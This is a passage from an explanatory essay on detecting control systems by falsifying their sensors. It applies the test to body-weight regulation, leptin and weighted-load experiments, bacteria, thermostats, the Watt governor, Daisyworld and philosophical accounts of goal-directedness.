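Body weight W can be modeled as 7,500 dW/dt = I + k(r − p) − eW, where I is baseline energy intake, eW is energy expenditure, r is the set point, p is the sensed weight, and k is how strongly intake responds to the gap between r and p. If the sensor is falsified by an amount b, so that p = W + b, weight settles at W* = (I + k(r − b))/(e + k). In this model, falsifying the sensor shifts the final weight by −kb/(e + k) if the body regulates toward a set point (k > 0), and has no effect if weight only settles where intake matches expenditure (k = 0).

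This has the same form as the heated room example, with k/e as the loop gain. If the reference value r is 80 kilograms and each kilogram of error changes intake by 90 kilocalories a day, this person also settles at 80 kilograms, with a loop gain of 3.

Both models predict that people regain weight after a diet. Suppose two people have dieted down to 72 kilograms, one with a controller for body weight and one without. The person without a controller goes back to eating 2,400 kilocalories a day but burns only 2,160, and regains half the lost weight in about 173 days. The person with a controller eats 3,120 kilocalories a day at first, and regains half in about 43 days.

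We could tell these two people apart by recording what they eat, as we could tell the two rooms apart by their fuel bills. But Müller and colleagues describe a closely controlled feeding study in which two ways of calculating people's energy balance disagreed by 800 to 1,000 kilocalories a day, more than the 720 that the controller adds in the example.

A false reading would distinguish the two people more clearly. If the signal read 8 kilograms too high, the person with a controller would settle at 74 kilograms, a drop of 6 and so a bias response of 0.75, while the person without one would stay at 80.

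### Feedback without a target

A system with a "settling point" can still have a sensor. The psychologists David Wirtshafter and John Davis introduced the term in 1977 for a system in which body weight feeds back on eating, but without a set point. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, gives the mathematics that their paper described only in words. Weight settles at s/h, where s is how strongly food stimulates eating and h is how strongly body weight inhibits it. Tastier food raises s and therefore the weight.

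The set-point equation can be written in the same form, without a target. "Eat 2,400 kilocalories, plus 90 for every kilogram below 80" is the same rule as "eat 9,600 kilocalories, minus 90 for every kilogram you weigh", so a false reading would shift the weight equally under either. As with Romanovsky's balance point for body temperature, the test can therefore show whether a body acts on a signal, but not whether the brain stores a target.

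Wirtshafter and Davis preferred the model without a target because it was simpler and explained more. Rats with damage to one part of the hypothalamus become obese, but they weigh no more than normal rats if their food tastes bad enough. Reducing s, the model's input for how good the food tastes, explains this. A raised set point could explain the obesity, but it offers no ready explanation for the effect of taste.

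### What diets and populations show

Speakman and colleagues cite evidence that dieters use less energy than before, and that overfed people use more. Their weight therefore changes less, and returns faster, than it would in a body with fixed habits. As evidence against a set point, they point out that people in many countries have become fatter since the 1980s, and that people tend to gain weight at college or after marrying. They argue that if a set point changes with marital status, it isn't fixed.

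The evolutionary model in *Fatness and fitness* gives a reason to expect the set point to move, because the best level of fat to defend depends on the food supply. The body can still be regulating its weight when the set point changes. But if the set point can move for any reason, every stable weight will seem to support the set-point hypothesis.

Keijer and colleagues argue for a settling point, based on experiments that switched mice between high-fat and low-fat diets with the same ingredients. The mice's weight came to depend on their most recent diet, not on an earlier, higher weight. The mice adjusted how much they ate, but not enough to keep their weight constant.

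Weight would also rise on richer food under a controller with a modest gain, but by less. If richer food raises I by 600 kilocalories, the passive person in the example gains 20 kilograms and the person with a controller gains 5. The diet experiments are therefore evidence against a strong defence of one fixed weight, but are consistent with weaker feedback.

### Leptin

In 1953 the physiologist Gordon Kennedy proposed that fat tissue produces a signal that the brain compares with a target. In 1994 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found a strong candidate for this signal, the hormone leptin, while studying a strain of severely obese mice. Fat cells release leptin in proportion to the amount of fat, and the hormone acts mainly on the hypothalamus.

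The obese mice, which geneticists call ob/ob, cannot make leptin. They eat far more than other mice and use less energy. A few people lack leptin because of a mutation, and they too become extremely hungry and obese. Giving them leptin reverses both.

In the equation, an animal without leptin has a reading stuck at zero. With that reading, the example person would eat 9,600 kilocalories a day and settle at 320 kilograms. Real appetites have limits, but the equation correctly predicts that eating and weight increase. Leptin deficiency is strong evidence against a purely passive account, in which fat stores do not affect how much an animal eats.

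A sensor stuck at one reading, such as one an experimenter has blocked, opens the feedback loop. Injecting leptin into someone who already produces it is closer to biasing the sensor, because the brain receives the signal of a fatter body. The injections reduce weight, more so at larger doses, but Speakman and colleagues report that the effect is much smaller than expected if body weight had a leptin-based set point. Most obese people already have high leptin levels.

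Falsely lowering the leptin signal works better than raising it. *Increased weight loading reduces body weight and body fat in obese subjects* (Ohlsson, Gidestrand and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which blocking the animals' own leptin increased fat as much in obese mice as in lean ones. Similarly, heating a thermometer that is already at the top of its scale doesn't change its reading, but cooling it does. An experimenter who only injected leptin could wrongly conclude that obese animals don't respond to it.

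Leptin rises and falls with recent eating as well as with body fat. Speakman and colleagues compare this to controlling a house's temperature while someone keeps pouring hot and cold water over the thermostat. The system could still work if the brain averaged the signal over a long period.

### Capsules and weighted vests

Jansson, Palsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Body weight homeostat that regulates fat mass independently of leptin*, tested whether the body also senses its weight through the legs. They fed rats and mice a fatty diet, then implanted a capsule in each animal's abdomen. Heavy capsules weighed 15 per cent of body weight. Control capsules were the same size but empty, and weighed about 3 per cent of body weight in mice and 1.5 per cent in rats.

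After 14 days the loaded mice weighed less than the control mice, not counting the capsules, by about 80 per cent of the added load. The lost weight was mainly fat. The effect lasted until the experiment ended at seven weeks. When the experimenters replaced heavy capsules with empty ones, the mice regained weight. Mice without leptin also lost weight under load, so the effect does not depend on leptin. Jansson and colleagues named the proposed system the gravitostat.

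If the bones register total weight, the capsule really raises that total but gives a false reading of the weight of the animal's own tissue. The animal loses tissue weighing 80 per cent as much as the capsule, so its total weight stays too high by 20 per cent of the capsule's weight.

Ohlsson and colleagues, from the same Gothenburg group, tested the idea in 72 people with mild obesity, randomly assigning them to wear a vest weighing either 11 or 1 per cent of their body weight for at least eight hours a day. After three weeks, the 33 people who completed the trial in heavy vests had lost 1.37 per cent more of their body weight than the 36 in light ones.

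Surgery might have affected the rats' weight, so Zlatkovic, Bellman and colleagues (2025), in *Increased weight-bearing load reduces biological body weight*, implanted empty capsules and waited two weeks before adding the load. They then filled some of the capsules with tungsten granules through a tube in the skin, bringing them to 15 per cent of body weight. The controls' empty capsules weighed 2 per cent. After nine days the loaded rats had gained 4.2 per cent less weight than the controls. In a pilot experiment the difference was 3.1 per cent after 14 days.

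Dividing each difference in weight by the difference in load gives a rough bias response:

| Experiment | Difference in load, % of body weight | Duration | Bias response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansson and colleagues, mice | 12 | 14 days | about 0.8 |
| Zlatkovic and colleagues, rats, main study | 13 | 9 days | 0.32 |
| Zlatkovic and colleagues, rats, pilot | 13 | 14 days | 0.24 |
| Ohlsson and colleagues, people | 10 | 21 days | 0.14 |

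These figures are rough because three weeks is a short time for a person to reach a new weight, and some of these bodies had probably not settled yet. The vests were also off for most of the day. The heavy group wore theirs for 8.4 hours a day, which amounts to an extra load of only 3.5 per cent if the body averages its load over 24 hours. The bias response would then be about 0.4, but nobody knows how a sensor of this kind would average.

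Timing does not obviously explain the difference between the rodent studies. Discover's *An 'Internal Scale' Could Regulate Weight Loss In Humans* reports that rats in the first study carried capsules of about 80 grams and lost about 55 grams in two weeks, more than two-thirds of the load. Rats in the later pilot experiment lost about a quarter of the load in the same time. The later rats had recovered from surgery before the loading began, so a heavy capsule on a fresh wound may have caused some of the earlier loss. The later rats were also still growing, and each group had only seven to ten animals.

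### The cost of carrying a load

An animal uses energy to carry a weighted capsule or vest, so even a body with no sensor for its weight could become lighter under load. In general, an experimenter who tries to falsify a sensor may change more than the sensor's reading.

Suppose that keeping a kilogram of tissue alive takes m kilocalories a day, and carrying a kilogram takes c. With a load L, a passive body settles where

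I = mW + c(W + L), so W* = (I − cL)/(m + c).

Each kilogram of load therefore lowers the settling point by c/(m + c) kilograms. If a fifth of the energy cost of each kilogram goes to carrying it, the apparent bias response is 0.2. The size of the vest trial's response, 0.14, would then not be evidence of a sensor. Jansson, Anesten and colleagues (2023), in *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation*, accept that this mechanism may need no sensor, but count it as part of the gravitostat. In the terms used here, it is a passive attractor.

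The rodent experiments give good reason to think that the energy used to carry the load is not the main cause of the weight loss. Jansson and colleagues found that loaded animals ate less than controls, while their oxygen use and activity did not differ significantly. When control mice were given only as much food as loaded mice chose to eat, they lost as much weight as the loaded mice. If carrying the capsule had used much extra energy, the loaded mice should have lost more. The loaded animals ate less even though genes that promote hunger were more active in them.

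An animal carrying a load might eat less because of discomfort or stress, rather than because it senses its weight. Pressure on the stomach is an unlikely explanation, since the capsules were the same size in both groups and loads under the skin of the back worked too. But Zlatkovic and colleagues found that food intake fell 20 per cent over the first two days of loading, long after surgery, and by days 7 to 9 the loaded rats in the main study were eating as much for their weight as the controls. Most of the weight difference had appeared by the second day, which could reflect a short-lived reaction to the sudden load. In the pilot, however, food intake stayed lower and the weight difference grew from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent.

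The most direct evidence for a sensor comes from work on osteocytes, cells inside bone that respond to strain. Jansson and colleagues used a toxin to kill many of these cells in mice, and the load then had no significant effect on body weight or fat. The extra energy needed to carry a load should not depend on osteocytes. But killing the cells can affect a mouse's health and weight in other ways, and each group had only about ten mice, so a weaker effect could have gone undetected. The 2017 paper describes the response as lost, while the 2023 review describes it as attenuated.

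A hormone experiment also counts against the idea that load reduces body weight simply because carrying it uses energy. Palsdottir, Windahl and colleagues (2019), in *Interactions Between the Gravitostat and the Fibroblast Growth Factor System*, found that load reduced the weight of normal mice of both sexes but not of mice that produced far too much of the hormone FGF21. The FGF21 mice also had to carry the capsules, and they were able to lose weight, since leptin still reduced it. However, they were much smaller than normal mice.

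The vest trial is harder to interpret because participants could feel whether their vest was heavy or light. Self-reported food intake did not differ between the groups, and the devices for measuring activity broke down. Four people in heavy vests reported reduced appetite, compared with none in light vests.

The typical man in Speakman and colleagues' calculation uses about 14 megajoules a day. If carrying an extra 10 per cent of his body weight raised this by a full 10 per cent, day and night, the extra energy over three weeks would amount to about 0.75 kilograms of fat. The heavy-vest group lost 1.5 kilograms more fat than the light-vest group, and wore the vests for only part of the day. The energy used to carry the vest therefore seems too small to explain the fat loss by itself, though the confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.6 to 2.4 kilograms. People who knew they had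 the heavy vest may also have eaten less or moved more.

### Results from other laboratories

About 20 years before the 2023 review, two other groups implanted weights in rodents on ordinary food. According to Jansson and colleagues, males lost body weight equal to about half the added weight, and females did not respond. Jansson's group attributes the weaker results to the ordinary diet, because it found a larger effect in obese mice than in lean ones. The review cites three laboratories for the effect of the capsules but only Jansson's for the role of osteocytes.

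Homing pigeons seem to respond even more strongly. When researchers glued a load of 5 per cent of body weight to the birds' backs, the birds lost 5 per cent of their own weight, and regained it when the load came off. That would be a bias response of 1, but flying with a load takes a lot of energy, so pigeons are poor subjects for ruling out the effort of carrying the load as the cause.

A centrifuge makes the whole animal heavier without surgery, but studies disagree on whether this reduces body mass. In *Effects of centrifugation and whole-body vibrations on blood–brain barrier permeability in mice*, 50 days at twice normal gravity reduced weight gain and food intake. In *Divergent Anabolic Signalling responses of Murine Soleus and Tibialis Anterior Muscles*, 30 days at the same gravity caused no significant change in weight. Jansson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies in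 which centrifugation generally reduced body mass.

*Feasibility of a Short-Arm Centrifuge for Mouse Hypergravity Experiments* suggests a different sensor, the inner ear. Two weeks at 1.4 times normal gravity slowed the growth of ordinary mice but not of mice whose inner-ear balance organs the experimenters had damaged. Both groups' bones bore extra load, so at that strength the slower growth seems to depend on the balance organs, perhaps through stress or something like motion sickness. This does not contradict the osteocyte result, since an implanted capsule does not change gravity in the inner ear. But it means that centrifuge studies cannot simply count as replications of the capsule experiments.

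### Two limits instead of one set point

Speakman and colleagues discuss another possibility, the dual intervention point model, in which the body corrects its weight only below a lower limit or above an upper one. Between the limits, food and habits determine where weight settles. The usual evolutionary argument is that animals below the lower limit risk starving, while those above the upper limit are easier for predators to catch. Genes may influence each person's limits.

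The model explains why weight can drift upwards for years yet resist a strict diet. Jansson and colleagues' 2023 review adds a proposed sensor for each limit, leptin for the lower one and the gravitostat for the upper one. In a direct comparison by the Gothenburg group, leptin reduced the weight of lean mice but not obese ones, and load worked better in obese mice. The division is less clear than this result suggests, because leptin had worked in the group's earlier experiment on mice fed a high-fat diet.

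Under this model, the bias response depends on starting weight. Suppose the limits are 65 and 85 kilograms, and a person eats 90 kilocalories a day less for each kilogram by which the reading exceeds 85. Someone who has settled at 75 does not respond if the signal reads 5 kilograms too high, because a reading of 80 is still between the limits. If it reads 15 kilograms too high, this person settles at 71.25, a bias response of 0.25. For someone who starts at 85, the same 15-kilogram error gives a response of 0.75.

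Results might therefore differ between experiments partly because some animals were closer to an upper limit than others, although obese animals also have more fat to lose. Giving lean and obese animals several loads would help to test this. The dual intervention point model predicts that lean animals will respond only to loads above a threshold, whereas a single set point predicts a response to every load, in proportion to its size.

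## When does the test give a wrong answer?

The sensor test gives a false positive when the falsifying device changes the variable directly. For example, carrying a weighted capsule takes energy, so it may make an animal lighter whether or not the animal senses its own weight. The test gives a false negative when something keeps a real controller from responding to the false reading. One more measurement usually reveals the error. A few systems are harder to judge because it isn't clear which part is the sensor, or whether there is one.

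### A magnet that turns dead bacteria

Some bacteria build chains of magnetic crystals inside themselves and swim along the Earth's field lines. Even dead cells turn with a magnetic field, as compass needles do, although the living bacteria might seem to sense the field and steer by it. In *Measurement of the magnetic moment of single Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense cells*, Zahn, Keller and colleagues (2017) killed the bacteria with formaldehyde, put them in a thick mixture of glycerol and water, and repeatedly reversed a magnetic field around them. They were measuring how strongly magnetic individual cells are, and used dead ones because living cells move about and blur the measurement.

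A magnetic field turns a needle with a torque proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Staddon's light-seeking animal follows the same rule when it turns towards a lamp, so the shape of the response can't distinguish passive turning from control. Suppose an experimenter believes that a bacterium has a magnetic sense and adds a sideways field as strong as the Earth's. The combined field points 45 degrees to one side, the bacterium turns by 45 degrees, and the experimenter records a bias response of one. Trials with other strengths and directions would give the same result, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake.

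The remedy is to repeat the test on a body that cannot respond. A dead cell cannot act on a false reading, so if it turns as far as a living one, the magnet itself turned them. The thale cress mutant without starch gave a similar check on the magnetised wedge, because its roots could still bend but had no starch for the magnet to push.

*Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis* describes magnetic bacteria that align passively with the field, swim actively and respond to oxygen, with the oxygen response playing the dominant role. The field reduces their search from three dimensions to a line, and they gather in a band where there is little oxygen. A cell may therefore control its depth but not its heading, so an experimenter has to test the two separately.

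### A false reading that never fades

Some heating systems use a sensor on the outside wall of the house. Such a system could supply exactly enough heat to keep the room at 20 degrees in any weather, warming it by 10 degrees when it is 10 outdoors and by 15 when it is 5. If someone makes the sensor read 3 degrees too high when it is 10 outdoors, the heater warms the room by only 7 degrees, and the room settles at 17. The test gives a bias response of one, as it would for a perfect controller, even though the heater never measures the room's temperature.

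Yet nothing in this system senses the room's temperature. A stove that adds 3 degrees warms the room to 23, and the heater's output does not change. Engineers call this arrangement feedforward control, and Weinberger notes that bodies also use it, for instance to regulate temperature. Its advantage is that it acts before a disturbance takes effect. But the heater does not act on a reading of the room's temperature, so it does not control that temperature in the sense used here.

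Recording the false reading shows the difference. In the heated room with a gain of 9, the reading jumped from 19 to 22 and then fell back to 19.3 as the room cooled. The outdoor sensor's reading jumps from 10 to 13 and stays there, because cooling the room doesn't change the outdoor temperature.

The test is less clear for a weak controller. With a gain of 0.5, the reading comes back only a third of the way, which an experimenter could miss. The stove helps tell the rooms apart, since it warms the weakly controlled room by 2 degrees and the feedforward room by 3.

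A sensor's reading can also recover because the sensor adapts. Many sense organs respond less and less to a constant stimulus, so the false signal fades by itself and the variable returns to where it started. An experimenter who measured only at the end would conclude that the sensor didn't matter. The remedy is again a second thermometer, read early and often. If the sensor's reading recovers without a matching change in the room, the sensor has adapted.

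### Weak loops and outputs at their limit

A controller with a gain of 0.1 moves the room by only 0.27 degrees when its sensor is 3 degrees off. If the temperature wanders by 0.3 degrees anyway, the experimenter will see nothing. Rearranging the formula for the bias response shows how strong a loop could have escaped notice:

G = s / (b − s),

where b is the false offset and s is the smallest shift that the experimenter could have detected. With an offset of 3 degrees and a detectable shift of 0.3, a loop with a gain of up to 0.11 could be present. An offset of 9 degrees lowers this limit to about 0.03. A negative result puts a ceiling on the gain and does not show that the gain is zero.

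Strong controllers fail the test too when their output has reached its limit. Suppose it is −15 degrees outdoors, and the heater at full power can warm the room by 30 degrees. The room settles at 15, short of its reference value of 20. If the sensor now reads 3 degrees too low, the controller calls for more heat, but the heater is already at full power and the room stays at 15. If the sensor reads 3 degrees too high, the room cools to 13.8, a bias response of 0.4 instead of 0.9. The blood vessels in a cold animal's skin may also be at their limit.

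In summer the same heater fails the test whichever way the reading is falsified. If it is 25 degrees outdoors and indoors, the heater is off. A sensor that reads 3 degrees too low still shows 22, which is above the reference value, so the heater stays off. Falsifying the reading in both directions catches the winter failure, but catching the summer failure requires testing in other weather. A direct disturbance gives a warning in either case, because a heater that is at full power or switched off does not respond to a small draught.

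### Two sensors, or three

Suppose the heated room has two temperature sensors and the controller averages their readings. If one reads 3 degrees too high, the average is only 1.5 degrees too high, and the room cools by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 degrees instead of 2.7. Engineers often give the more reliable sensor more weight. The usual rule weights each sensor by the inverse of its variance, so if one sensor's random errors are twice as large as the other's, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The same 3-degree offset then cools the room by 0.54 degrees if it is in the worse sensor and by 2.16 degrees if it is in the better one.

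These two shifts add up to 2.7, as they must when the controller simply combines weighted readings. An experimenter can use this sum to detect an overlooked sensor. The heated room's response to the stove implied that its sensors' bias responses should total 0.9. If the only known sensor gives 0.45, something else is resisting the stove.

When a room has two equal sensors and only the known one is frozen at 19 degrees, the stove changes the room's temperature by 0.55 degrees, far less than the 3 degrees expected if nothing were correcting it. To a tester who knows of only one sensor, the remaining resistance might come from a second sensor or, as in the spring-like arm, from something passive. The tester could tell which only by finding and falsifying the second sensor.

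Controllers that reject implausible readings are harder to detect with this test. A controller with three sensors, for example, can simply use the middle reading, so falsifying one sensor has no effect, however wrong its reading is.

| Sensors | False readings, each 3 degrees too high | How far the room cools |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | 2.7 |
| Two, averaged | One | 1.35 |
| Two, averaged | Both | 2.7 |
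| Three, middle reading used | One | 0 |
| Three, middle reading used | Two | 2.7 |

A controller can also compare a reading with earlier ones, as a trained agent with memory might. No ordinary room warms by 3 degrees in a second, so a sudden jump of that size suggests a fault. Suppose a controller averages two sensors but ignores either one when it differs by more than 2 degrees from both the other sensor and its own recent readings. A sudden offset of 3 degrees in one sensor then has no effect, while an offset of 1.5 degrees cools the room by 0.68 degrees. Making the false reading larger, which helps when the loop is weak, causes the test to fail here. It is better to start with a small offset, increase it slowly, and bias every sensor of the same variable together so that they agree.

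Animals change which signals they use, so the test may miss a control loop that operates at other times. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, give the example of someone at a loud party who stands still, follows one voice and filters out the rest. An experimenter who altered another voice would see no response, though the listener could have followed that voice a minute earlier. They add that an agent's internal state may also change the gain with which it responds to feedback, so a test on a satisfied animal may miss a loop too.

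### Arms that sense and act

In the Watt governor the experimenter cannot reach the sensor without touching the output, because the same pair of arms does both jobs. Turning throws the heavy balls outwards while gravity pulls them down, and at a steady speed the two balance when

cos θ = g / (lω²).

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, l is the length of the arms, ω is the speed of the spindle that carries them, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For half-metre arms at 45 degrees, the speed is about 50 turns a minute. The weight of the balls cancels out, so in this simple model heavier balls would not change the engine's speed, but longer arms would reduce it.

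Suppose an experimenter tries to fake a high speed by holding the governor's arms out wide. This also holds the valve in place, which opens the control loop. The engine's speed changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the steam's turning force and the load's, and the governor can no longer balance the two. With too little steam, the engine slows until it stalls or friction happens to balance the forces. If the arms are held low instead, the engine races. The experimenter cannot tell whether the false reading or the closed valve slowed the engine, because holding the arms out caused both.

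A light spring that pushes the arms outwards works better, because the arms can still move. They swing out, the valve lets in less steam, and the load, rather than the spring, slows the engine. As it slows, the arms sink back to their original angle, the only one at which the steam matches the load. The reading has then recovered completely and the engine is running more slowly, as the test predicts for a controller.

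An experimenter who recorded the steam supply instead of the speed would wrongly report no response, because the steam supply also returns to its old value. Weinberger explains that in the long run only the load determines the steam supply, just as only the tap's inflow determines how fast water leaves a bathtub. Weinberger calls this matching, as opposed to fixing a quantity at one value, and argues that accounts of the governor have neglected it. The bathtub matches its outflow to its inflow too, so matching distinguishes the governor from a bathtub no better than negative feedback does.

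The equation for the arms also shows that if a heavier load requires cos θ to rise from 0.70 to 0.77, the engine settles about 5 per cent slower. A letter in Farm Collector's *Of Engines, Governors and Nomenclature* calls this effect well known, within limits at which the valve is neither fully open nor practically closed. Outside those limits the output is saturated, and the sensor test would fail as it does with the heater on a very cold night.

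Some philosophers would object that the governor has no reading to falsify. Van Gelder gave four reasons for denying that the arms represent the engine's speed. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. A correlation between arm angle and engine speed would not make one represent the other. Angle and speed are not even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the speed except when the engine is running steadily. Lastly, angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relation van Gelder thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

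Bechtel gives the main reply in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. He divides the governor into three parts that work on different principles. Steam and load drive the flywheel, centrifugal force moves the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot open the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that can move the valve. Bechtel argues that anyone explaining the governor would have to mention this, whether or not they used the word "representation". When the arms lag, they still stand in for the speed, though late and with some error. One thing can also stand in for another while the two affect each other.

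Bechtel has the better argument about how the governor works, since van Gelder's own description relies on the arms rising with speed and closing the valve. The test can be run without settling their dispute, because it needs only a place where an experimenter can change the relation between speed and steam without braking the engine. Bechtel's division of the governor into parts gives two such places, the arms and the linkage. A mechanic can lengthen the arms, or adjust the linkage so that the valve closes further at every arm angle. Either change slows the engine. The arms' lag behind the engine's speed doesn't matter, because the test compares settled speeds.

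### A planet with no thermometer

James Lovelock proposed that living things help to keep the Earth habitable, and critics such as Richard Dawkins objected that this would take foresight or planning. Lovelock answered with an imaginary planet called Daisyworld. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) works out a version in which the only plants are black and white daisies. Both grow best at 22.5 degrees and not at all below 5 or above 40. Black daisies absorb more sunlight, so they are warmer than white ones and warm the planet, while white daisies cool it.

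Where black and white daisies both survive, each kind must grow just fast enough to replace its dead. Both die at the same rate and compete for the same bare ground, so they must grow equally fast. The growth curve is symmetrical about 22.5 degrees, so the black daisies must be as far above that temperature as the white ones are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's figures, their temperatures differ by 10 degrees, so the black daisies settle at 27.5 degrees and the white ones at 17.5, however bright the sun is.

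In *Daisyworld*, this holds while the sun's brightness varies from 0.75 to 1.38 times its standard value (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008). A bare planet would warm from about 6 degrees to 52 over that range. Wood and colleagues compare the daisies to a pair of reins, each of which can pull but not push. A heater alone is like a single rein, so it can't cool a room in summer.

No part of Daisyworld senses the planet's temperature, so an experimenter who looked for a planetary sensor might class the planet with the bathtub. But each daisy responds to the temperature where it grows, and that response can change without any change in temperature. Suppose someone breeds daisies that grow as though it were 3 degrees warmer than it is. Their growth now peaks at 19.5 degrees, so the local temperature settles at 24.5 degrees for black daisies and 14.5 for white ones. White daisies spread, reflect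 more sunlight and cool the planet. If only the white daisies have the false response, both local temperatures fall by 1.5 degrees, just as they would if one of two equally weighted sensors were falsified.

The planet's average temperature changes by even more than the offset. In Wood and colleagues' simplified solution, it falls by about 3.5 degrees when all the daisies are off by 3 degrees, a bias response of about 1.15. In the same solution, an increase in sunlight that would warm a bare planet by 1 degree cools Daisyworld by about 0.15 degrees. The responses to a disturbance and to a bias add up to one, as they did in the heated room, but here the response to the disturbance is negative.

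By this test, Daisyworld is a controller with its sensors spread over the ground. Replacing its plants is like replacing the governor's arms with longer ones, because neither change supplied any of the cooling or braking that followed. The pressurised bathtub failed this condition. Still, temperature acts directly on a plant's chemistry, so there is arguably no report to falsify, and a reader who wants a sensor to be an organ or a device can reasonably count Daisyworld as a borderline case.

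### Reference values stored nowhere

Watson and Lovelock write that "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system". Their equations include 22.5 °C as the temperature at which daisies grow best, but neither kind of daisy settles at that temperature. The planet's average temperature also depends on the daisies' colours and on the sun.

Weinberger shows that the textbook equations for the governor similarly contain a constant "desired" arm angle. The arms settle at whatever angle the load requires, so the desired angle would have to change with every load. Treating it as a constant does no harm, because the changes cancel out when one solves for the speed. The desired angle is a convenience of the notation, and no part of the governor holds it.

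Weinberger contrasts this with integral controllers such as cruise control, which must track their deviation from a desired speed and so need some internal counterpart of it. That is true of controllers that add up the deviation themselves, but the float and valve of a toilet cistern do not, and the only trace of the water's level is the height at which the float shuts the valve.

An experimenter can define a system's reference value without finding where it is stored, by breaking the feedback loop and varying the sensor reading until the correction stops. In the heated room, the heater stops correcting at a reading of 20, however its rule is written. The governor stops correcting at the speed at which the valve shuts completely, and no engine with a load would settle at that speed. Failing to find a stored set point is therefore not evidence against control.

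### Where the system ends

Whether a reading counts as false depends on what the experimenter takes the controlled variable to be. The lamp beside the thermostat falsifies its reading of the room's temperature, but if the controlled variable is the temperature of the thermostat's metal strip, the lamp is an ordinary disturbance, which the heating system corrects well.

The boundary of a system is also partly a choice. Bechtel points out that two coupled systems can be redescribed as one. Weinberger repeats an example in which a cyclist turns the pedals, which turn the wheel, but someone who flips the bicycle over can spin the wheel to turn the pedals. Which part counts as the outside influence depends on who is using the bicycle and how.

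The test can give different results for a remotely steered robot alone and for the robot together with the person steering it. Tummala and Hartmann discuss such robots because the person can decide how to move while the robot does the moving. Suppose a person watches a robot arm through a camera and guides its gripper to a cup, while the arm uses its own joint sensors and motors to hold whatever position the person commands. If someone secretly alters the camera picture so that the cup appears 10 centimetres to the left of its true position, but the gripper still appears where it is, the gripper ends up 10 centimetres to the left of the cup. The arm alone would not respond to the picture. If someone falsifies a joint sensor instead, the arm alone settles in the wrong place, and its bias response is near one. When the person watches through an accurate camera, they see the error and change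 the command, so the arm ends up at the cup and the bias response of the robot and person together is near zero.

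## Does being fooled by a sensor show that a system has a goal?

A person steering a robot arm towards a cup clearly has a goal. It is less clear whether the arm has one when it holds a commanded position, although a false joint reading causes it to make errors much as a false picture does for the person. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what separates systems with goals from systems that merely end up in the same place. Most looked for the answer in how a system responds to disturbances, so most had trouble with the ball in the bowl, which also returns to its place after a push.

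### Signals from the goal

The modern argument grew out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

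In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise. They call active behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as heading for some final condition. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, because the hands have no final position to reach, even though somebody built the clock for a purpose. They call purposeful behaviour "teleological", the traditional word for explanation by ends, if the remaining error relative to the final condition controls it, as in a target-seeking torpedo.

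The ball in the bowl is passive, so it doesn't count as having a goal. But a soaring bird is also passive by this standard, because it rides on moving air, and a bird can soar towards its nest. Requiring feedback is more useful. Rosenblueth and his co-authors argue that a system can only reach a goal if "some signals from the goal" direct it at some time, though not necessarily for the whole movement. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the strike, so a false image would mislead the snake beforehand but make no difference once the strike had begun.

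A system with feedback may also never settle. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that overshoots a moving light, turns back, overshoots further, and finally misses it. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. An experimenter could not measure where such a system settles, but a false reading would still shift the point around which it swings.

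### Letting the ball in and keeping it out

In the 1950s the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite tried to explain goals in terms of flexible behaviour. Sommerhoff asked whether a system modifies what it does to suit its target, and Braithwaite asked whether it reaches the target under a variety of circumstances. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) explains that this approach is attractive because it covers falcons, missiles and body temperature in the same causal terms, without mentioning intentions. However, it also counts a ball that passively rolls to a low point as having a goal.

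Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the ball from the systems that have goals because it has no parts that respond to one another. When a target ship moves, the sound reaches the torpedo from a new angle, and several of the torpedo's parts work together to turn the rudder. The biologist Ernst Mayr called the ball's behaviour "teleomatic", meaning that natural laws alone govern it, and kept "teleonomic" for processes guided by an internal program, such as the instructions he thought an animal's genes contain.

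A thermostat obeys natural laws too, so Mayr's distinction depends on what counts as a program. Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the idea of a program fits modern genetics badly, because genes respond to their surroundings instead of issuing fixed instructions. Mayr thought that feedback only makes a programmed process more precise, so a negative result in the sensor test would not have led him to deny that a process had a goal, even if it ran to its end without any sensor. He was willing to count even a clock as goal-directed.

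Nagel's best illustration was the Watt governor. If someone disconnects it from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms. Their connection depends on how the machine is put together, not on a law of nature alone. Bedau answers that the same is true of a bowl, since nothing returns the marble to the middle once the bowl is in pieces.

In Bedau's view, complexity does not give a system a goal either. His example of a complicated system without a goal is a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature, which changes the length of the rubber band.

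The sensor test separates the governor from both of Bedau's examples, the pendulum and the marble in a bowl. Traffic changes the length of the pendulum, but no signal in the apparatus depends on where the bob is. If a camera tracked the bob, and a circuit strengthened a magnet on the right when the bob strayed left and one on the left when it strayed right, an experimenter could shift the camera's picture and the bob would settle off centre. Similarly, a mechanic can change how the governor's arms respond to speed while the engine keeps running, whereas breaking the bowl only removes the forces on the marble.

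### The cat at the empty mousehole

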